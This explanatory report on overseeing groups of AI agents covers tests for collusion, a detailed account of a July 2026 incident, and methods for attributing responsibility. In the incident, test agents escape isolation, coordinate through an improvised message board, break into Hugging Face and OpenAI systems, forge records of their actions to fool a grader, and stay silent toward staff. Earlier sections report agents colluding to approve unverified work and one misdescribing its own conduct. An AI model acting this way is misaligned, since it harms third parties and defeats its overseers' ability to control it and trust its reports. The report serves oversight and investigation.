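In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the teams did. The teams would look guilty in a log of sent messages, because the agent that placed the order was sent the request in at least 94% of cases.

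When that agent placed the order, the message had entered its *context*, the text its model can read, in only 47% to 67% of cases. The researchers then reran failed episodes and blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages. Opus 5 teams honored 73% of the requests in these reruns, compared with 46% in reruns without the block. An overseer's records should therefore show when a message enters an agent's context as well as when it arrives.

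### Four tests that change one thing

These explanations predict different results if the overseer changes one part of the situation. The marketplace can test this by running saved copies of the agents in a simulation many times, because the agents' choices vary. The *reference agent* in the table is an agent that the overseer knows follows the rules.

| Test | If it makes a difference | If it makes no difference |
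|---|---|---|
| Remove the communication channel | The agents needed the channel, but perhaps for innocent reasons | The agents may collude without messages, remember an earlier deal, or act alike innocently |
| Replace one suspect with a reference agent | The pattern depended on the suspect, or the newcomer would disrupt any group | The others can sustain the pattern alone, or the suspect had no part in it |
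| Replace the shared model in some agents | Similarity between copies contributed, innocently or by making collusion easier | The shared model is not the main cause, but shared news could be |
| Compare behavior before and after contact | Contact may have started the pattern, as may anything else that changed then | This contact didn't start the pattern, but earlier contact might have |

Removing a channel can improve results even when nobody is colluding. In the clinic setting, Opus 5 agents that had shared patient notes but no direct messages succeeded with 81% of urgent patients, compared with about 70% for agents that could also message each other. In the computing setting, however, removing messages cut the Opus 5 team's score from 30% to 7%.

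Collusion can also outlast the messages that started it. *Sticky Collusion* saved the histories of 45 pairs of agents once they had begun to approve unverified work, then resumed each history with one change. After the rewards stopped, deleting past chat from the agents' memories ended joint approvals between GPT-6-Luna agents and reduced them to 45% of episodes between Gemini agents. DeepSeek agents continued in every episode. Wiping the whole memory ended joint approvals in all three models.

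Replacing one agent in these pairs with a fresh copy also ended joint approvals, provided the rewards had stopped. But the remaining agent still approved unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the fresh copy never did. If the rewards continued, the fresh copy often learned to approve unverified work too. Joint approvals appeared within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. An overseer should therefore look at each agent's own choices soon after the swap, before the fresh copy adapts.

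The choice of reference agent matters too. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two patient pricing agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. Replacing one with an agent that cared only about immediate profit reduced this to 10%, but replacing it with a smaller model left it at 21%. The marketplace should make the same swap in groups it doesn't suspect, to measure how much the new agent changes prices by itself.

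Changing the shared model helps test for collusion because different models agree less often than copies do, but different models can still collude. In *Sticky Collusion*, joint approvals resumed in 69 of 90 runs after a newcomer with a different model joined, while rewards continued. A lower price after the change can also have a cause other than the end of collusion. In Agrawal and colleagues' auctions, the average trade price was $91.44 when all sellers used GPT-4.1, $88.63 when all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $89.37 in mixed groups. The mixed groups may have traded at lower prices than the GPT-4.1 groups simply because Claude sellers ask for less.

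Comparing agents' behavior before and after contact requires knowing how they behave when they aren't colluding. *Sticky Collusion* had a clear baseline because new agents reject unverified work. The paper also tested two simulated markets, but new agents there didn't price competitively, which made it impossible to isolate the effect of collusion. A comparison group helps rule out other events as the cause of a change. If prices rise by $1.20 among agents that made contact and by $0.90 among similar agents that didn't, contact explains at most about 30 cents of the rise.

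### Intent

Even clear evidence of coordination may not prove an offense. US competition law generally doesn't punish firms just for matching each other's prices. Courts look for further evidence, such as signs of an agreement or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. Under US law, spoofing requires that the trader meant to cancel the order. *Operational Agency* (2026) warns that an AI system's harmful act can consist of thousands of small decisions, with no mind to examine for intent and no communication to trace.

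One option is to judge agents by their stated reasoning. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared what nine models wrote about their pricing with how they actually priced. In markets with two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 98% of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel, and its reasoning openly described cooperative aims, so reading that reasoning would have exposed it. Mistral 7B earned 18% of the extra profit without using any cooperative language. Lee and Park reasonably conclude that reading an agent's reasoning can't be the only safeguard, but their results don't support the claim in the paper's subtitle that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion.

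An agent can also misdescribe its own conduct. After the rewards stopped in *Sticky Collusion*, one DeepSeek agent wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept," even though the protocol required it to reject.

Investigators can also change the conditions and see what the agent's conduct depends on. When the pairs in *Sticky Collusion* learned that rewards had ended, they still approved unverified work in 56% to 100% of episodes, so the prospect of a reward wasn't the only thing sustaining the practice. When the researcher let complete logs through, the same agents approved only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. They had come to accept summaries as sufficient evidence but weren't trying to get bad work approved, neither of which was obvious from the approvals alone.

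*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) describes similar tests for bidders. The tests check whether an agent could profit in the short run by abandoning the pattern, whether the others would punish it, and whether the pattern would collapse if agents cared only about immediate profit. Lee and Park object that such tests take a lot of computation and may fail if an agent recognizes the test and adapts its reasoning.

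An overseer could also ignore intent and judge agents by their effects. Keppo and colleagues favor this approach because high prices harm consumers whatever process produced them. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) adds that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people on the assumption that it is difficult and unstable, and that this assumption may not hold for AI agents. The evidence on this is mixed. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers but only 3% above it with five.

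The main objection to judging collusion by effects alone is that they can't distinguish a cartel from the neglectful sepsis team or the agents that crowded onto one road, and they may not identify the responsible agent. Idowu and colleagues also warn that harsh penalties for every kind of coordination could discourage useful cooperation. Effects do justify limiting the damage, since hospitals overpay for gloves whatever the cause. But an overseer who accuses agents of collusion should also have evidence of what their conduct depended on, supported by their stated reasoning.

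### Matching the response to the evidence

The right response depends on the cost of a mistake as well as the strength of the evidence. Let *p* be the probability that a group is colluding, *H* the harm that an intervention would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of intervening if it isn't. Intervening is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

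Suppose collusion costs hospitals $2,000 a day. Requiring a person to approve every price change would prevent this but cost an innocent group $500 a day, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 20%. Pausing the agents would cost an innocent group $8,000 a day, so *p* has to be above 80%. One alert raises *p* to only 4%, which justifies neither response. Two independent alerts raise it to 67%, which justifies the approval rule but not the pause. If the agents were instead doing $1 million of damage a day by attacking hospital computers, the threshold for pausing them would be only 0.8%, so a single alert would be enough.

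Idowu and colleagues similarly propose first limiting an agent's trading partners, then removing it temporarily, and finally banning it. The table shows how these ideas apply to the glove marketplace.

| Strength of evidence | Action | What the marketplace would do |
|---|---|---|
| One alert, or several with overlapping mistakes | Watch | Save the records and run an independent test |
| Independent alerts that no innocent explanation fits well | Restrict | Require a person to approve price changes, and limit messages between the agents |
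| Tests that tie the pattern to the suspects, or severe harm in progress from any cause | Stop | Pause the agents, and copy their memories before resetting them |
| Signs of an agreement, punishment of price cuts, or an operator's instruction to coordinate | Refer | Send the competition authority the records, the test results and any innocent explanations that remain |

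## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI had to interpret alerts about its own agents. About 1,200 agents taking a hacking test found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI developed, ran and oversaw the agents, so it had far more records than the glove marketplace would have. Even so, it didn't connect its agents with the attack until a week after the attack ended.

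Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on August 26. The METR report is by three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

### From a hacking test to a real attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a secret code, which proves that it broke in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, without the filters that limit hacking by its public models. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers.

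Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's own tests, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They could all install software from one internal repository, where they noticed traces of other agents' activity. On July 8, they began leaving messages there. By the end of July 13, they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this improvised message board.

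Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret codes without breaking into anything. But they assumed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject a code obtained this way. According to METR, OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive the grader. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information there about how the grader worked.

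On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day, agents exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets, first to read confidential data and then to run their own commands. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access in several places. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

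### The warnings OpenAI received

OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong on four occasions.

| Date | What staff found | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| June 27 | Agents probing the internal network and passing messages through the repository | On-call responders | Advised that the test didn't need to stop |
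| July 5 | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of the repository | Incident responders | Rebuilt the repository and closed the flaw |
| July 19 | Unusual activity by accounts connected with the repository | Incident responders | Stopped the test |

Agents in training used the first board in May. One needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. By May 26, agents had used information from the board to get onto the internet. The internal team therefore saw both the communication and the escape more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the board or why the agents' communication mattered.

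On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the network probing, and responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym. OpenAI doesn't explain why they let the test continue. The test gave each agent a particular piece of software to attack, and OpenAI's internal network wasn't part of the task. The responders may still have thought the probing was innocent, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. Pausing would have delayed the test briefly, while the possible harm from continuing included a break-in at another company. By the earlier rule for weighing a delay against possible harm, even a small chance of serious harm would have justified a pause.

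Agents had gained administrator control of the repository on June 26, but responders found the evidence only after heavy traffic from the agents crashed the repository late on July 4. The responders took it offline, reported the flaw to the software's maker, and started a clean copy, which erased the agents' messages. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

These repairs addressed how the agents had broken in, but not their tendency to look for each other. OpenAI had trained the internal model while the first board was in use. On July 8, less than a day after the first of the new runs that METR examined, agents found another way to leave messages in the repository.

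The alert on July 19 was about a break-in at OpenAI, not Hugging Face. Agents had begun to break into OpenAI's own systems, and a monitoring tool detected unusual account activity. Responders began shutting down the test about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, and took control of one of the machines that ran the repository.

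### How Hugging Face detected the attack

Hugging Face found the attack while it was still in progress. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine activity in its security data. Only several warnings taken together revealed the attack. The company cut off the agents' access on July 13 and announced the break-in three days later.

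Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 itself. OpenAI's filters also blocked requests from METR's researchers until OpenAI gave them unfiltered access. An overseer should therefore arrange access to a suitable model before an incident.

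The analysis showed Hugging Face that its attacker was a large group of autonomous agents, but not which model they used or who ran them. OpenAI had that information but didn't know its agents were responsible. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

The two companies connected their cases on July 20. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's repository and the same storage account. An unrelated attacker could have found the same exposed credentials, but probably would not have used the same repository and storage account.

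### Tracing messages to their authors

METR's researchers had a copy of the message board and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's reasoning and actions, including when it posted or read a message. The researchers could match the transcripts to the board to work out who wrote a message, who read it and what the readers did next. Agents chose their own names on the board, and the matches showed that each name usually belonged to one agent.

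At first, OpenAI gave the researchers only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. To find out how much was missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random, excluding files, and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

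OpenAI then searched for every transcript from the test that mentioned the board and found 1,196. This simple search worked because all the agents had used one shared resource. It would have failed if they had colluded without messages or kept changing channels.

The researchers drew a new sample of 100 messages. They found the exact action that posted 93 of them and identified the probable author of another six, leaving one unexplained. METR concludes that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of it. The sample is too small to justify quite that much confidence, because results this high could occur by chance even if the true figures were as low as 95% and 87%.

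The sample also came only from the main board. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the messages agents exchanged through the repository, but some agents also shared information through outside services.

The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the researchers estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them. In about 139,000 tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The method was least reliable near the beginning and end of a transcript.

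### Coordinators and recruits

These matches showed that the agents had organized themselves. About ten hours after the main board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger allowance of computing time. The founder sent it detailed notes, and the second agent took over, dividing the work among hundreds of agents. METR estimates that it sent about 20% of all assignments on July 9 and 5% by July 11. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, either directly or through another agent.

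Some agents recruited others to try risky experiments. They looked for agents that were running out of time, or that expected to fail because they had already seen their secret code. An experiment could ruin a volunteer's chance of passing but give the other agents information. When one volunteer hesitated, a recruiter argued that the volunteer's sacrifice would "save hundreds". The agents also agreed on rules for claiming a task, asking others to wait, and vetoing a plan, though they didn't always follow them.

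Mostly different agents led the attack on Hugging Face. METR's analysis identified 11 main coordinators, all of which stopped running early on July 12, when many agents' runs ended at once for unknown reasons. The attack slowed sharply afterward. This resembles the earlier test of removing a suspect, but the slowdown is only weak evidence of how important the coordinators were, because so many other agents stopped at the same time.

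The board's founder didn't lead the attack either, but METR believes the founder's request for Hugging Face credentials set off the search for them. This contribution matters for dividing responsibility, but an investigator who looked only at who gave orders during the attack would miss it.

On July 13, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name. At least 19 agents then began to add digital signatures to their messages, and they sent 429 signed messages. The signatures could also help an investigator, but they cover less than 1% of the messages.

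### Missing and false records

Most transcripts are missing a small part of the agent's activity. Agents' computing environments sometimes crashed and restarted from an earlier point, which erased recent entries, and some transcripts end too early. OpenAI didn't copy the message board until July 20, a day after agents had gained control of the systems that stored it. METR saw agents try to change or delete messages but found no attempt that succeeded. However, it had no transcripts from July 19, when such tampering would have been easiest.

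At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain false entries. Agents had found a way to make the record show one command while a different command ran, and shared the method with others. They did this to make their cheating look legitimate to the automated grader. A tamper-evident log wouldn't have prevented these entries, because they were false before any log recorded them.

All the false entries METR found were small tests and easy to recognize. METR found no agent that had falsified a long series of actions or successfully changed an earlier entry, but a more skillful forgery would have been harder to find. METR's first search for deception missed even the obvious false entries. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries METR found, unless those logs differ from the transcripts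 OpenAI gave to METR.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, excluded questions about its own safeguards and response, and could remove confidential information from METR's report. METR says it stands by its conclusions and that, except where noted, nothing important to them was removed. But it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting decisions.

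### Investigators that made mistakes

Many of the transcripts were millions of words long, and the researchers had only six days at OpenAI's offices. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the researchers could check only part of this output.

The investigating agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the suspects' point of view. One suspect had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, but the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation".

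GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. METR noticed no deliberate deception by its analysts but couldn't rule it out. Hugging Face avoided this problem by using another developer's model, although it didn't know at the time whose agents it was investigating. Repeating the most important parts of METR's analysis with an unrelated model would make the results more trustworthy.

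METR's findings vary in how much they depend on the AI analysts. The figure of about 1,200 agents is close to the number of transcripts that a simple text search found. The figure of about 700 attackers is less certain because it comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of those transcripts.

### Why agents joined

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. The analysts also examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

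| Reason for joining | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared credentials or computing resources | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work, or to do a share of it | 25 |
| To restart the software they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

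METR's researchers didn't check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected the attack to help with their own task, and only a quarter were following an assignment or a division of labor. An overseer who looked only for orders would have missed most of the recruitment. But agents also acted to help others. They freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some gave up their own chance of passing.

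Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did, though one agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to a dataset.

OpenAI traces this behavior partly to training. In some training tasks, agents were rewarded after exploiting their environment, including one that copied an answer it had broken in to find. OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they extended this habit to unofficial channels. During one training run for the internal model, serious cases of unauthorized communication became much more common.

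The board's own contribution is less certain. Rose and colleagues' stricter definition of collusion requires that communication cause the harmful actions. The timing supports a causal role, because the share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent showed that Hugging Face's servers would disclose data. But METR's transcripts include only agents that used the board, so there is no comparison group for estimating how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own. METR also couldn't rerun the episode with the internal model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

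### Why no agent alerted staff

A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered reporting the others to a human or another outside party, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no obvious way to contact anyone and didn't look for one. Agents with doubts sometimes asked for permission on the message board, as if it could be granted there.

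The agents often discussed how to get past automated security checks but rarely mentioned hiding from people, so their silence doesn't seem to have been a plan to deceive staff. An overseer could give agents a simple way to report misbehavior and tell them when to use it. Idowu and colleagues go further and propose rewarding such reports, but the agents in this incident didn't even have an obvious person to tell. OpenAI's published plan for preventing another incident doesn't mention a reporting channel for agents.

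### OpenAI's remedies

By July 20, OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It stopped all use of the internal model on July 25 and moved its saved versions to restricted storage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company also paused other model work and delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

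OpenAI's longer-term plan includes stricter isolation of test environments, training that discourages cheating, and more monitoring of agents' written reasoning. OpenAI aims to have the monitoring system notify staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under this rule, the responders on June 27 would have needed a good reason to let the test continue.

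OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack reached Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its detection methods after learning what to look for, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the system raises. If the monitor often interrupted legitimate hacking tests, staff would feel pressure to dismiss its alerts.

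The method would also work less well if agents learned to hide their reasoning. In this incident, they falsified records of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a grader with full access could have read both.

OpenAI also tested the safeguards it uses in its public products. In preliminary experiments, the products' standard instructions and software made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs that OpenAI examined. OpenAI left these safeguards out in July because it wanted to measure everything its models could do.

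### Official investigations and lawsuits

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on July 21, US state officials took the lead. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported on August 4 that 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records, including notes that an agent had left for itself about escaping its controls.

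Later that month, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for information (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). The investigation concerns whether the company's safety controls and oversight broke state consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, has also served a subpoena, as Baker (2026) reported on November 2 in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

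California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state claims that a lack of safeguards led to the attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). It is suing under a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices, and it also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). California wants the court to order changes at the company (Newsday, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

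California alleges that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents. The state still has to prove its case. METR describes OpenAI as very forthcoming, but METR had agreed to examine one incident within limits that OpenAI set. Investigators also need the records of the other incidents to determine whether the July attack was part of a pattern.

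The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to customers, so its smaller part in the attack might still fall under the rule. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish the records of what engineers asked for and what the agents did.

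## Dividing responsibility among the agents

OpenAI could stop its whole test in July 2026 once it knew that its agents were misbehaving. An operator whose business depends on its agents would rather stop only those at fault, so it has to work out what each one contributed.

A fine has no effect on an AI agent, so a finding against one matters for how people use the finding. An engineer using it to repair the agent needs to know which changes would have prevented the harm, even if the agent that has to change did nothing wrong. An overseer deciding whether to restrict the agent also needs to know whether it broke a rule. An investigator using the finding as evidence about the operator, whose legal liability is a separate question, also needs to know whether the agent did what the operator asked.

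### The but-for test

The simplest test of cause is to ask whether the harm would have happened without the agent's action. Suppose three agents trade in a small market where the price collapses if they sell 300 units or more within a minute. Agent A sells 200 units, and agents B and C sell 100 each, for a total of 400. Each agent's only alternative was to sell nothing.

Without A's sale, the total would have been 200 and the price would have held, so A caused the collapse. Without B's sale, the total would still have been 300 and the price would still have collapsed. The same is true of C, so the test clears both, although the price would have held if neither B nor C had sold.

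The test fails completely when each action is enough by itself to cause the harm. If A and B had each sold 300 units, neither would count as a cause, because the other's sale would still have collapsed the price. The test also fails when one action causes the harm before another can. Suppose A sells 300 units, the price collapses, and the exchange halts trading just before B's order to sell 300 units arrives. If A hadn't sold, B's order would have gone through and caused the collapse instead, so A doesn't count as a cause under the test, even though only A sold anything.

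Failures to act cause a different problem. Suppose agent D has the job of blocking any sale that would take the total to 300, and does nothing. An investigator who deletes recorded actions one at a time will never test D, because D's log is empty. The investigator could instead ask what would have happened if some agent had blocked the sales, but then every agent with access to the blocking command seems to be a cause. To single out D, the investigator has to know whose job it was to block the sales.

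Hu and colleagues' measure of a party's contribution, described earlier, has the same weakness. It compares the probability of harm with and without the party, so it would assign B and C zero contribution.

### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more general test for what they call an *actual cause*. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, it works like this:

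1. Write down what each agent did and how the harm depends on it. In the example, the price collapses if sales reach 300.
2. Choose one or more actions to change.
3. If necessary, choose some other facts to hold as they really were.
4. Work out what would have happened. If there would have been no harm, the chosen actions may be a cause.
5. Check that changing only some of them would not have been enough. This keeps irrelevant actions out.

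A's sale is a cause by itself. B's and C's sales are a cause together, because removing both leaves a total of 200 and removing only one leaves 300. A's and B's sales together are not a cause, because removing A's alone is enough.

The investigator can solve the problem of the late order by holding fixed the fact that B's order never went through. Removing A's sale would then have prevented the price collapse, so A's sale is a cause. B's order isn't a cause, because canceling it would have changed nothing.

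In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern quantified this idea as the *degree of responsibility*. It equals 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the harm depends on the agent's own action. The collapse already depends on A, so *k* is 0 and A's degree is 1. The collapse depends on B only after removing C's sale, which lowers the total to 300. That is one change, so B's degree is 1/2, and so is C's.

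Lawyers reach a similar result with the *NESS test*, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An action passes if it belongs to a set of actions that was enough to cause the harm and would not have been enough without it. A and B together sold 300 units, which was enough, and neither sold enough alone, so both pass. C passes by the same reasoning, applied to A and C.

### Dividing a total

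Suppose the collapse cost other traders $60,000. The agents' degrees of responsibility add up to 2, so charging each operator the loss multiplied by its agent's degree would collect $120,000. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, divides a fixed total. Each agent's share is the fraction of all possible orders of selling, one agent at a time, in which its sale brings the total sold to 300 or more.

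| Order of sales | Agent whose sale causes the collapse |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A causes the collapse in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3, or $40,000. B and C each have a share of 1/6, or $10,000.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| But-for test | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
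| NESS test | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley share | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The last two rows differ because the degree measures how close an agent's action came to deciding the outcome, while the Shapley share measures how much of the total an agent should bear compared with the others. If another agent had also sold 100 units, removing A's sale would no longer have prevented the collapse. All four agents would then have a degree of 1/2, even though A sold twice as much as any other. The Shapley shares would still reflect that difference, with 1/2 for A and 1/6 for each of the others. The degree is more useful to an engineer who wants to know how many agents have to change, and the Shapley share is more useful for dividing costs. Neither depends on what the agents stood to gain, which Colosseum's coalition regret measures.

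The Shapley value can also take account of luck and ability. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. Braking would have given the first car an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance. Even if both had braked, there was a 12% chance that neither would stop, so the cars share responsibility for only the remaining 88 percentage points.

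If the second car had braked, the first car's failure to brake would have raised the chance of a crash from 12% to 60%. Because the second car didn't brake, the first car's failure raised the chance from 20% to 100%. The first car's share of the responsibility is the average of these two increases, 64 percentage points. The second car's share, calculated the same way, is 24 points. The first car's share is larger because its braking was more likely to prevent the crash.

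### Letting a language model find the culprit

These calculations require knowing what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. With real logs, researchers often just ask a language model which agent was at fault. The usual test of this approach is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, experts labeled the agent at fault and its *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have let the team succeed. Du and Chen report that the best language-model judges at first named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%.

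Results have improved a lot since then. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from a team's final answer and traces it back through the points where one agent handed work to another. It shows the judge those steps in detail and only an outline of the rest. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that traces how mistakes spread and where agents got stuck in loops. EMFA shortlists at most four errors and asks the model whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

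| Method | Model | Judge knew the right answer to the task | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple request | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | No | about 69% | about 45% |
| CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| CoLFA | GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 66.3% | 46.7% |

A recent model can achieve most of the improvement in naming the responsible agent without any special method, but a special method still helps to find the exact step. EMFA's result is impressive because it was achieved with a much older model and without being given the right answers. Even so, an overseer who restricted whichever agent these methods named would restrict the wrong one about three times in ten.

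Errors are harder to attribute in longer logs. On a benchmark of 1,140 runs that average 156 steps, CoLFA identified the right agent about 52% of the time and the exact step only 22% to 24% of the time. It came within five steps of the error in about a third of runs. Many transcripts from the July incident were much longer than those runs.

### Misleading high scores

Some methods do far better on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), which contains 12,326 failed runs. The benchmark exactly replays successful runs up to a certain point and then inserts an error, so the step where each failure began is known. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 90.9% of the benchmark's text-based runs, but in only 27.1% of 218 naturally occurring failures. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a similar gap, with 91.4% on inserted errors and 27% to 45% on natural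 failures.

Part of the gap may come from there being far fewer natural failures to train on. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that inserted errors can also leave obvious traces. In one of the agent systems in *Who&When Pro*, the agent stopped recording its reasoning right after the inserted error. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, was therefore correct 99.7% of the time.

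Xu and Gao trained judges on these runs, and the judges scored almost 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Judges without this training lost at most 9 points.

The wording of a single step can also reveal an inserted error. On another benchmark, a simple classifier that read one step at a time tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3%. It did better on inserted errors (66% against 48%) but much worse on natural ones (20% against 55%). An overseer should therefore choose an attribution method by its results on natural failures.

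Natural failures pose a different problem because experts can reasonably disagree about the cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible explanations and that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are. Du and Chen report that in 58.7% of the runs in Who&When, an agent whose role was to check or direct the others stayed silent during the decisive error and wasn't labeled as the culprit. A judge that named this agent would be marked wrong even though its answer was reasonable.

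All these benchmarks are about agents that failed at a task. Agents that had colluded might try to mislead the judge, so the judge's accuracy in an investigation of collusion would probably be lower than the published rates.

### How Audita finds causes

Du and Chen's Audita can attribute responsibility to several agents or to none. It works in three stages from the signed log described earlier. Suppose that in the trading example, agent E also tried to sell 200 units, but the exchange rejected its order because of a formatting error.

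- **Gate.** Audita checks whether each action took effect and contributed to the harm. It drops E's order because E sold nothing.
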